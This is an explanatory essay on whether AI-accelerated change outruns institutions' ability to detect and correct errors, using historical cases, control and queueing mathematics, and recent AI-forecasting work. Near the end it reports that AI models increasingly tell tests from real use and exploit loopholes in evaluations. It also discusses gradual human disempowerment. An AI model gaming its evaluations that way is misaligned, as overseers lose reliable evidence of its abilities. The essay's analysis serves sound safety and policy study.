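# Whether AI-driven change outpaces society's capacity to detect and correct errors

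## What error correction requires, and why speed matters to it

An error here means an action, design, rule or belief whose results the people affected would want changed if they saw them. To correct one, a society must notice it, find its cause, decide on a response, carry out that response and check that it worked. Philosophers, sociologists and engineers have long asked how well institutions correct errors. AI has revived the subject because correction takes time and AI may leave less time for it.

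The sedative thalidomide shows how the harm from an error can depend on when it is caught. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Four years passed before physicians traced a wave of malformed newborns to the drug and the company withdrew it, in November 1961. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, a firm applied for approval in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety thin and was still asking for more when the news arrived from Germany. The drug never went on general sale there for morning sickness, although some children were harmed because doctors had handed out trial samples. Kelsey had not known about the malformations when she first objected, but a rule let her delay approval long enough for evidence to arrive from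 other countries.

The response delay is the time between when an error starts causing harm and when a response takes effect. In West Germany it was about four years, and no response could repair the damage to the children affected. The question is whether AI-driven change will make more of society's errors end this way, with harm growing faster than people can notice it and act, and whether AI tools for monitoring, forecasting and deliberation could shorten the response delay enough to compensate.

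### Who does the correcting

| Stage | Who usually does the work | Where it tends to stall |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears | Nobody yet; the faulty product or rule is in use | Effects take years to show, or fall on people with little voice |
| People notice a signal | Journalists, doctors, customers, staff who speak up | Cases look unrelated, or reporting them carries a penalty |
| Someone finds the cause | Scientists, accident investigators, courts hearing evidence | Several things changed at once |
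| Someone decides on a response | Regulators, legislators, judges, company boards, voters | Those who gain from the error resist |
| Someone carries it out | Public agencies and firms | The faulty thing has become hard to replace |
| Someone checks the result | Scientists, auditors, regulators, the press again | Attention has moved elsewhere |

Because these stages mostly run one after another, their delays add up, and time saved at one can be lost at the next. A newspaper may expose a dangerous product in a week, but a court may take years to rule on it. No single body runs the whole sequence. A court can order a remedy but usually needs an injured party to bring the case. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, as Kelsey did, if the law gives it the power.

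Markets and elections each span several of the table's categories. A shopkeeper who charges too much sees sales fall and lowers the price, even if nobody tells him why customers left. A 2024 essay on policy-making from the economics site Econlib points out that prices provide both feedback and an incentive to respond to it. This kind of correction can be very quick, but it fails when buyers cannot see the harm, as with thalidomide, or when the harm falls on someone outside the sale. Elections apply more widely, since voters can punish almost any failure, but they follow a calendar, and removing officials may not undo their mistakes.

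### Small steps and removable rulers

The case for building institutions around correction comes largely from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that nobody can forecast the course of a society, because what people know affects what they do and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Any large plan will therefore have consequences that its makers did not foresee. Popper concluded that reformers should change one institution at a time, aim at a specific problem such as unemployment, compare the results with what they expected, and adjust. He called this piecemeal social engineering. The changes need to be small because a government that alters many institutions at once cannot tell which change had which effect.

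Popper applied the same idea to politics. Instead of the old question of who should rule, he asked how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and he valued democracy chiefly because voters can dismiss a government without bloodshed. Authoritarian planners, by contrast, silence the critics who would have told them what their policies were doing.

Popper's rule concerns the scope of reforms, but it also implies a limit on their pace. A society can't compare a reform's results with its expectations until those results appear. If it follows one small reform with another before then, the effects of the two become hard to separate, just as they would be in one large reform.

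An Econlib essay questions whether small steps are enough, even at a slow pace. It argues that decades of piecemeal fixes, each creating the problem that the next had to solve, made American health care overcomplicated and fragile. The essay borrows the writer David Epstein's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where rules are stable and feedback is quick and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where feedback may be late, missing or misleading and next year's work may not resemble this year's. Car design is a kind environment, and social policy is very far from one. One can reply that unchecked fixes are not the method Popper described. The point about wicked environments is harder to answer, and it bears directly on AI, because the faster conditions change, the less useful past lessons become, even if they were drawn carefully.

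The physicist David Deutsch turned Popper's remark about rulers into a general test. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he judges political institutions by how easily they let people detect that a ruler or a policy is a mistake and remove it without violence. Picking the right policy at the outset counts for less, since problems that nobody foresaw will come anyway. Deutsch concludes that a society's safety depends on how fast it can create the knowledge to solve those problems, and that a society that holds back discovery to be safe will have less knowledge when the next one arrives. It must never destroy its means of correcting mistakes. This tradition therefore offers a reason to learn as fast as possible, as well as the best reason for going slowly enough to learn.

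### Law behind industry

The sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag" two decades before Popper wrote. His *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922) observes that people say they live in an age of unprecedented change, and that culture is changing while human biology changes no faster than it did. Ogburn divided culture into material culture, which includes tools, machines and factories, and adaptive culture, the laws and customs by which people adjust to them. Cultural lag is the period after material culture has changed and before adaptive culture has caught up.

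Ogburn's fullest example is compensation for injured American workers. Before 1840 the country had fewer than 3,000 miles of railroad in operation and little machinery that could injure workers. Ogburn estimated that industrial accidents had become common enough to call for a compensation system by some point between 1850 and 1870, but the states did not have a satisfactory one until around 1915. In the meantime an injured worker had to sue, and his employer could argue that he had accepted the risk, that he had been careless, or that a fellow worker was to blame. In 44 per cent of the 902 accidents that New York's labour department investigated, the victim received no compensation.

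Failure to detect the problem explains less of this delay than the word "lag" suggests. Alabama amended its liability law in 1885, and six more states followed the same British model by 1907. At least thirty years of the half-century therefore came after legislators had begun to respond. Better detection alone would have done little for those workers, because the measures legislators passed were too weak for the problem.

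The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected in 1959 that people who talk of lag present a judgement as a fact about the order of events, because calling a law late implies that it should already have changed. He was right about that, and anyone who uses the idea should explain who wanted the change and why. Defining an error by what the affected people would want makes the judgement explicit but doesn't settle it, because they may disagree.

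In Ogburn's account, the lag eventually closes. Later writers on technology policy have made a stronger claim, known as the pacing problem, that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Larry Downes's *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) contrasts exponential change in technology with incremental change in social, economic and legal systems, which would imply that the gap keeps widening. This contrast is hard to measure because statutes and computer chips have no common unit of speed, and a legislature can pass a sweeping act in a month after doing nothing for twenty years. Even if the gap is widening, it does harm only where errors grow while laws and institutions lag behind.

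### Control that arrives too late

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argues that people cannot always interfere with a machine just because they built it. Wiener observed that, within a limited range, machines act far faster than people. People may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, he argued, but understanding it may take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task. Their criticism may then have no effect "until long after it is relevant". His evidence, which was modest, came from checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours.

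Wiener distinguished between losing control because one cannot act and losing it because one does not know that action is needed. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand, because he does not sense the position of his body. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may lack the information he needs to know when to use it. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

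The factory example shows that machinery need not be clever to ruin its owner, even when he has six months to switch it off. He is ruined because the factory makes so many bottles before news about sales reaches him. With the same delay, a workshop making ten bottles a day would have left him with only a shed full of unsold bottles. Whether a delay is long or short depends on how fast the harm builds up, and for simple systems engineers can calculate how much delay a controller can tolerate.

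Wiener wanted human understanding to advance in step with the performance of machines. He wrote that when a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. This requires getting things right the first time, which Popper thought beyond human powers in social affairs. Wiener did not estimate how often this danger would arise, but he rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

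Twenty years later, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar of technology policy David Collingridge described how the difficulty arises over the life of a technology. Early on, control is feasible, but people know too little about the technology's harmful consequences to justify it. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" because investment, habits and other technologies have grown up around it. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

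Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has called the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two differ, because even a parliament able to pass any law in a day would not know in a technology's early years what to forbid. Speed makes the dilemma worse by shortening the time between when a technology's effects become visible and when it becomes entrenched.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars quote the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He advised societies to favour corrigible technologies, meaning ones where people can still change course without too much expense or disruption; to keep several technical options open; to choose systems whose performance suffers little from mistakes; and to prefer many small units over a few enormous ones that depend on specialised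 infrastructure. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid the biggest mistakes with a new technology before they knew much about it. Thalidomide suggests another option, which is to let other countries go first. The United States could act both early and with good information because other countries had already used the drug, with terrible results. No country can learn from others in this way if a product launches everywhere on the same day.

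### Three claims about AI

People who argue that AI threatens error correction tend to conflate three claims: that AI makes more errors, that it makes errors spread faster, and that it weakens the means of noticing them. Each could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence and remedy.

Whether AI makes more errors depends on its error rate and the number of decisions it makes. A system that errs half as often as the clerk it replaces but makes a hundred times as many decisions will produce fifty times as many errors. If the number of investigators and judges stays the same, the backlog of uncorrected errors will grow, even though no single error does harm any faster than before. More accurate systems would help, and so would more investigators.

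Faster spread lets a single error do more harm before anyone corrects it. A clerk who misreads a rule harms the people whose files he handles, while the same misreading in a program that a thousand offices use appears in all of them at once. The useful measure is the damage doubling time, which is how long the harm from an uncorrected error takes to double. It is distinct from the rate at which AI systems become more capable. One repair to shared software can also reach every office, but only after someone has found the fault.

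The most serious claim is that AI makes errors harder to notice. Wiener already thought that learning machines would leave their designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions. Staff who no longer do a job may also lose the skill to judge whether a machine is doing it well, and plausible machine-written text could make it harder for journalists and scientists to pick out a true report of harm. These problems lengthen the earliest stages of the response delay. They also make the evidence on everything else unreliable, because the number of recorded errors falls when people stop noticing them, and this looks like success.

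There are four positions in this debate. The first is that AI-driven change will outpace correction, because human thought, learning and institutional timetables do not speed up with the technology. The second is that society will adapt in time, because new technology comes into use slowly enough for people to find its faults and build defences. The third is that AI can speed up the detection, diagnosis and repair of errors enough to keep pace with those it brings. The fourth, pacing, is that developers and governments should slow or time the advance of the most capable AI until safeguards can keep up.

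## How much delay a correcting system can bear

Wiener's bottle manufacturer accumulated unsold stock at a steady rate, so twice the delay meant twice the stock. Similarly, in Ogburn's example of injured workers, each further year without a compensation system added roughly another year's accidents. Delay does far more damage when a harm spreads itself, as when an infected computer infects others or people who believe a false report repeat it.

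### Harm that doubles while people respond

If the response delay is T and the damage doubling time is d, a self-feeding harm doubles T/d times before anyone stops it. It therefore grows by a factor of 2^(T/d).

| Damage doubling time | Growth over a 12-month delay | Growth over a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 64 times | 8 times |

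Halving the delay reduces the multiplier on harm to its square root, which makes far more difference for fast-growing harms than for slow-growing ones. If harm starts doubling twice as fast, a society has to respond in half the time to keep the damage the same.

Some harms also become irreparable past a certain point, such as the death of the last breeding pair of a species. If that point lies at M times the initial harm, people have d × log₂(M) to act, where d is the harm's doubling time. With a doubling time of four months and a limit at 32 times the initial harm, they have five doublings, or 20 months. Halving the initial harm would add only four months. Releasing a product to one customer in a hundred would add about 27 months, provided that the smaller harm grew no faster.

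Harm cannot keep doubling indefinitely. A faulty program can damage only the offices that have installed it, and once nearly all offices have done so, further delay adds harm at a steady rate. The formula therefore overstates the harm from long delays when few offices could install the program. Even then, the fault has reached almost all of them by the time the doubling stops.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The worrying case is when the interval is shorter than the response time, which they write as τ_capability < τ_response. If a developer changes a system every month and regulators need six months to respond, several more versions will be in use before the response to the first one arrives. Regulators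 then face Popper's difficulty of telling which change had which effect. But the inequality does not measure how much harm the changes do. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat it as proof that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready.

Either comparison requires a measured response delay. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a way to measure it for robots that run on general AI models. Observational lag lasts until the robots' deployment and their effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or jobs until support reaches the people affected. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal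 regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu adds that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while most go unreported, so anyone measuring the lags should also measure how complete the reporting is.

Even this test can understate the delay, because an enforceable obligation can change long before the problem is corrected. Alabama amended its liability law in 1885, decades before injured workers had a satisfactory system. Measuring the delay until a response works avoids this mistake, but someone then has to check that it worked.

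Breaking the delay into stages also shows how much speeding up one stage can help. Suppose an agency takes six months to notice a harm, four to decide and two to act. Instant detection would cut the total only from twelve months to six, a kind of limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Even so, a harm that doubles every two months would grow 8-fold during the shorter delay instead of 64-fold.

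### Errors waiting their turn

Most agencies have many errors to deal with at once. In the long run, the average backlog equals the rate at which errors arrive multiplied by the average time each takes to correct. This rule, which John Little proved in 1961 and is now called Little's law, holds for almost any queue that is not growing without end. If 20 errors arrive each month and correction takes six months on average, the average backlog is 120. If an automated system makes fifty times as many errors as the clerks it replaced, and correction takes as long as before, the backlog will be fifty times as large. To keep the backlog from growing, the agency would have to cut the average correction time to a fiftieth.

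In practice the correction time is likely to rise as well, because new errors have to wait while earlier ones are corrected. In the simplest queueing model, errors arrive at random and a single office handles them one at a time, with some taking much longer than others. The average time to correct an error, including the wait, is 1 divided by the office's capacity minus the arrival rate. An office able to handle 100 errors a month would perform as follows.

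| Errors arriving per month | Average time to correct one | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days | 1 |
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |

A 10% increase in workload between the last two rows makes the delay ten times longer. The office cannot save idle hours for later, so every busy spell leaves a queue that only spare capacity can clear. At 99 errors a month, it has almost no spare capacity. If 110 arrive each month, the backlog keeps growing by ten a month. An agency can therefore seem to keep up for years and then fall badly behind after a modest increase in work.

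Average delays also understate the damage, because in this model a few errors wait far longer than the average. If delays vary in that way around an average of 12 months, a harm that doubles every 12 months multiplies by 3.3 on average, compared with 2 if every delay lasted exactly a year. The long waits add more harm than the short ones prevent. If the harm doubles every four months, the longest waits add more harm than all the others combined, and the average is limited only by the point at which the harm saturates. An agency can reduce this damage without hiring anyone by taking the fastest-growing errors first, but only if it can tell early which ones they are.

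### Acting on old news

In the cases so far, each response ended the error it addressed. Many authorities instead adjust their response continually, as a central bank does with interest rates. For them, delay lets harm accumulate and can also cause a correction to push in the wrong direction, because it is based on old information.

The equation x′(t) = −k·x(t−τ) describes an authority that pushes back against a deviation in proportion to its size but sees it only after a delay. Here x is the deviation, x′ its rate of change, τ the delay and k the strength of the reaction. Without delay, a stronger reaction removes the deviation sooner, but with delay the deviation dies away only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) includes a proof of this classical result. An authority working with year-old figures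 can safely remove up to about 13 per cent of the deviation it sees each month, and trying to remove 20 per cent causes growing swings.

At the limit, each full swing lasts four times the delay. The correction for a peak therefore arrives a quarter of a swing late, when the deviation is already back at zero, and pushes it past zero in the opposite direction. The authority also sees this new deviation late, so its next correction overshoots the other way.

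A strong, delayed reaction can even destabilize a system that would have settled on its own. Control-engineering notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a system whose deviations fade without intervention. It remains stable under instant feedback of any strength, but with a one-second delay, a reaction stronger than about 2.26, in the example's units, makes it unstable.

Itkin tested whether a similar effect appears when the people being regulated respond to the regulator. His simulation has 240 agents in six loosely connected communities. At each of 500 steps, an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical conduct. Radical conduct brings the largest reward unless the institution punishes it, and the chance of punishment depends on how radical the population was some steps earlier. One type of agent followed a fixed policy and ignored enforcement. A second reacted at once to the latest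 alarm level and had no memory, and a third learned from past rewards and punishments. Itkin ran each combination of agent type and delay 50 times and counted a run as "runaway" if the radical share passed 40 per cent during the second half of the run.

| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
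| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents turned radical whenever the alarm was low, and the punishment arrived after they had driven the alarm back up. Their runs became unstable abruptly, with 90 per cent stable at a delay of two steps but 62 per cent runaway at three. Learning agents did better because they remembered earlier punishments. The zeros for fixed agents follow from the design, since agents who ignore enforcement cannot be part of a feedback loop.

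"Runaway" is a strong word for these results, because the radical share swung widely but did not grow without limit. In the runs labelled runaway, its average over the second half never exceeded 30 per cent. The runaway rate also depends on the threshold Itkin chose. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, the rate was 100 per cent with a threshold of 30 per cent radical and 64 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent. He deliberately chose settings in which the theory predicted instability, so the simulation shows how delay can destabilise a population, but not how often this happens in real institutions.

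Itkin also made the institution switch more sharply between tolerance and punishment. At a delay of 15 steps, this raised the runaway rate among learning agents from 16 to 64 per cent. In another test, he gave the institution a learning algorithm but kept its information just as delayed. The runaway rate fell from 32 to 20 per cent, but with only 50 runs the difference could be due to chance. If the drop is real, a more capable regulator would do somewhat better even with old data, though the test mainly produced more runs with smaller oscillations and few additional stable ones.

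### Errors that grow by themselves

Authorities have more trouble correcting a deviation that also grows by itself. If it grows at rate a, the equation becomes x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ). A reaction weaker than the growth (k < a) fails at any delay, and one that is too strong produces widening swings. A range between these limits may work.

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) calculate that range in *Stabilization of Nonautonomous Linear Parabolic Equations with Inputs Subject to Time-Delay*. For a growth rate a and a reaction strength k, the longest tolerable delay is arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²). As a approaches zero, this becomes π/(2k), the limit for a deviation that does not grow. A stronger reaction always shortens the tolerable delay, which comes close to 1/a only when the reaction is barely stronger than the growth. No choice of k works unless the delay τ is shorter than 1/a. Since a equals 0.693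 divided by the doubling time, this limit is about 1.44 doubling times.

| Strength of reaction, relative to growth | Longest tolerable delay, in doubling times | With a doubling time of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above 1 | 1.44 | 5.8 months |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 4.3 months |
| 2 | 0.87 | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.6 months |

An authority that takes 12 months to respond can therefore control only errors that take more than 8.3 months to double. Even if an error takes a full year to double, the authority's reaction must be between 1 and about 1.67 times as strong as the growth. Itkin recommends gradual responses over sharp ones, which is sound for errors that do not compound, but too gradual a response fails to control errors that grow.

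An authority can tolerate a longer delay if it also responds to the current trend in the error. In *Time Delays in Control Systems*, Mirkin (2024) derives the same limit for a controller that reacts only to the size of the deviation. Reacting to the accumulated total of past deviations as well does not raise that limit, but reacting to the current trend can raise it to as much as twice the delay, or about 2.89 doubling times. An authority with a 12-month delay could therefore, in principle, control an error that doubles every five months, but not one that doubles every four.

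Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove that no fixed linear rule can exceed this doubled limit if it must work for every delay from zero up to the maximum. They warn that a controller built to approach the limit may be too fragile for practical use. Rules that change over time can exceed the limit. If deviations persist without compounding, there is no limit, because a gentle enough correction works with any delay. Whether an error compounds therefore matters more than whether the institution correcting it is slow by ordinary standards.

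These limits apply only when the cause of an error remains and an authority has to keep offsetting it, as with fraud that continues to spread. A response that removes the cause can still work after a long delay. Withdrawing thalidomide would have stopped new prescriptions whether it happened after one year or ten, although the longer delay would have harmed far more children.

### Forecasts in place of speed

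An authority that cannot act sooner may still be able to act on a forecast. Suppose a harm stands at 100 and doubles every four months, and any measure needs 12 months to take effect. A response designed for a harm of 100 will take effect when the harm has reached 800. If the authority can forecast that figure, it can design its response for 800 from the start. Engineers call this predictor feedback.

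The forecast has two parts. The authority projects the present harm forward over the delay and then allows for measures that it has ordered but that have not yet taken effect. If it leaves out the second part, it will look at a harm that has not started to fall, order the same correction again, and end up with several times the response it needed. In the standard notation, which appears in *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019), the rule is

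u(t) = K { e^(DA) x(t) + ∫ e^((t−s)A) B u(s) ds },

with the integral running from t − D to t. Here D is the delay, x the present state, A describes how the state develops without intervention, B how actions affect it, u the actions, and K the strength of the reaction. With an accurate model, each response suits the state that exists when it arrives, and the delay disappears from the control problem. Even a rapidly growing deviation then becomes controllable despite a long delay. This does not contradict Middleton and Miller, whose limit concerns a single rule that must work across a whole range of delays. A predictor is built for a particular delay that the authority knows.

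The forecast also does not undo the harm that occurs before the first response takes effect. In the example, the harm still grows eightfold in the first year unless someone foresees it before it begins. After that, predictor feedback prevents an authority from making things worse, which is a smaller benefit than preventing the initial damage.

It also depends heavily on the model. A small error in the assumed growth rate makes the forecast less accurate the further ahead the authority has to look. Suppose the harm doubles every three and a half months but the authority believes it takes four. Over 12 months the harm will grow 10.8-fold, about a third more than the 8-fold growth the authority expected. Over 24 months it will grow about 116-fold, 81 per cent more than the expected 64-fold.

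Karafyllis and Krstic (2012), in *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays*, calculate how accurate the controller's model has to be in a simple case. The controller assumes that a deviation stays constant unless someone acts on it, but in reality it can grow or shrink by some fraction at each step. If responses take r steps to arrive, that fraction must be below 1/(r + 1). The limit is therefore 50 per cent per step for a delay of one step, 25 per cent for three steps, and just over 8 per cent for eleven. At exactly 1/(r + 1), the unforeseen growth can cancel every correction, so the deviation never shrinks. Karafyllis and Krstic then redesign the controller to make it less sensitive to this kind of error.

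*Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (2015) shows mathematically that when the model differs from the real system, the delay that the predictor was meant to remove reappears in the feedback loop. The authority must also know the delay itself. *An LMI Condition* finds that predictor feedback stays stable when the delay varies around an expected value, provided the variation is small enough. A court or legislature may take three months over one case and three years over the next, so its delay is much harder to plan around than a machine's. Better forecasting, by AI or by people, can therefore make up for some slowness, but it is hardest to use in institutions with long and irregular delays, which need it most.

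### From one variable to a society

Every formula here tracks one quantity, but no single quantity measures how wrong things are in a society. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them, and they acknowledge that the two have no common unit. The pacing problem also compares two things without a common unit. In a combined score, improvements elsewhere could hide a failed safeguard, and a constant gap might already be dangerous.

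People also respond to what regulators do, as Itkin's agents did, so an error's growth rate may change as soon as someone acts on it. A regulator with only one kind of response may also be unable to counter several kinds of error, however quickly it reacts. Cyberneticians call this limit requisite variety.

The calculations are more useful for particular harms, where someone can estimate how fast the damage is growing and how long a response would take. The same agency may be responsible for a fraud that doubles every month and a loss of staff skills that doubles every five years. If it takes 12 months to respond, the fraud will have grown to about 4,000 times its original size, and the loss of skills will have grown by 15 per cent.

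## The case that change will outrun correction

People who expect change to outrun correction think that AI will bring more errors and make many of them grow faster, while society takes about as long as it does now to respond. The most detailed argument is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which holds that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

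### A century of technology in ten years

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a system of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends allow the number of copies of such a system to grow about 25-fold a year. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, this growth barely affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades and possible within one, it accounts for most of the growth in total research effort. Before that point the extra copies matter less, because running more copies of a system does not give it abilities it lacks, such as picking a good research question.

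They sketch two scenarios for the decade after AI draws level with human researchers.

| Average growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |

Research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, and researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because some experiments are slow and equipment is scarce. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold over the decade.

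That margin depends on how far extra thinking can replace waiting. If more than a tenth of the time from idea to product in some field goes on steps that AI cannot shorten, such as following patients through a drug trial, new products in that field can never arrive ten times sooner, however many AI researchers join in. Companies could run more trials side by side, but any trial that builds on earlier results would still have to wait for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average across fields is what counts, and that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's progress even if medicine stood still. This is plausible, but it implies a decade in which software regulators face far more change than medicines regulators.

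### People who keep their old pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while human thought, learning and institutional timetables do not. If everything accelerated together, the same history would take less time, but courts still give each side weeks to prepare its case, and elections still come every four or five years.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses a thought experiment to show how faster change would leave less time for decisions. It compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have taken a quite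 different and much riskier course.

The example is weaker than it looks because much of the crisis consisted of people on both sides reading messages, arguing and waiting for replies, which would not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse's other illustration avoids this problem. In it, the century's technologies arrive on their real dates, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, so people have a tenth of the time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it.

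Societies have usually adapted to new technology by trial and error, often over a lifetime or longer, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that method to become too slow. West Germany took four years to withdraw thalidomide. If invention were ten times faster, forty years' worth would arrive during a four-year delay.

The argument that faster technological progress will leave more errors uncorrected assumes that errors arrive in proportion to new technology. If they do, and technology advances ten times as fast, an office that can correct 100 errors a month and now receives 50 would receive 500, and its backlog would grow by 400 a month. But some inventions remove errors, as better tests for drug safety have done, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress. Their argument is strongest for irreversible decisions, such as letting one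 leader control an automated army. AI advisers might improve such decisions, but some may have to be made before anyone has built an AI that people can safely trust with them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case depends on rapid progress. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose the power to correct their institutions even if AI improves only step by step.

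Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people, however imperfectly. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. Less visibly, economies and governments cannot run without human work. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and educated clerks has reason to build schools and keep its citizens reasonably content, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the historical growth of political rights to this need. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms therefore pay people to produce things and earn the money back by making what people want.

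If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and a strike would cost an employer little. People harmed by a bad policy would still notice it and complain, but officials would lose less by ignoring them. Detecting errors faster would not help if officials then did too little to stop them from growing.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people might not act in time to stop decisions shifting from humans to AI. Firms that keep close human oversight would lose business to firms that hand more decisions to AI, and the winners could spend their profits on shaping laws and public opinion. The early stages might also look like success, because output would grow and people could become richer in absolute terms even as their share of economic decisions shrank. The usual signs of a failing policy, such as falling incomes, would appear late or not at all.

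Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies have slowly built up cultural "antibodies" to spam, online radicalisation and addictive games, mostly by suffering from them first. AI could produce and test persuasive material much faster than people learn to resist it. Until now, a belief that badly harmed its followers also weakened the community that spread it, which limited the damage. That limit would loosen if AI systems spread beliefs among themselves and to people.

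One objection is that a vote does not depend on having a job. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and remains a democracy. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. Several oil-rich monarchies have never held a national election that could remove the ruler. These cases suggest that a government that needs little tax from its citizens may keep good institutions it already has but is under less pressure to create them. They cannot show what would happen if a state needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen such a society.

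*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for a different weakness, their assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stops before AI can replace people in most kinds of work, employers and governments will still need them. These scenarios can unfold slowly, but they require AI to become very capable eventually.

### Acting before the evidence is in

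Governments must decide how to respond to these arguments before anyone can confirm them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with the help of more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI systems quickly become more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

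This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with the further difficulty that developers may replace one generation of AI systems before people finish studying it. The findings may still apply to the new systems, but checking whether they do also takes time.

Bengio and colleagues report that testing systems before release, which could shorten the wait for evidence, has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use or exploit loopholes in them. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) also finds that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now reach their ceiling in months, after which evaluators can no longer use them to distinguish a somewhat better system from a much better one.

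The evidence dilemma can arise without an explosion in research. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, and only a slowdown would avoid the dilemma. The dilemma does not settle how early governments should act, because that depends on how much harm a mistaken rule would do. A mistaken reporting requirement that officials can repeal next year would do much less harm than a ban on a useful medical tool.

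### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The forecast of a century in a decade depends heavily on AI improving AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this loop could continue without more computer chips. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, probably outpacing the growth in research effort. If AI did all the research, each doubling would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so progress would keep accelerating. Months-long training runs and limited computing power for experiments would slow this down, though Forethought finds plausible ways around both. Such acceleration would soon make rules that identify dangerous systems by the computing power used to train them outdated.

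People still do much of the research, so how strong the loop is today is a separate question. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work without human involvement.

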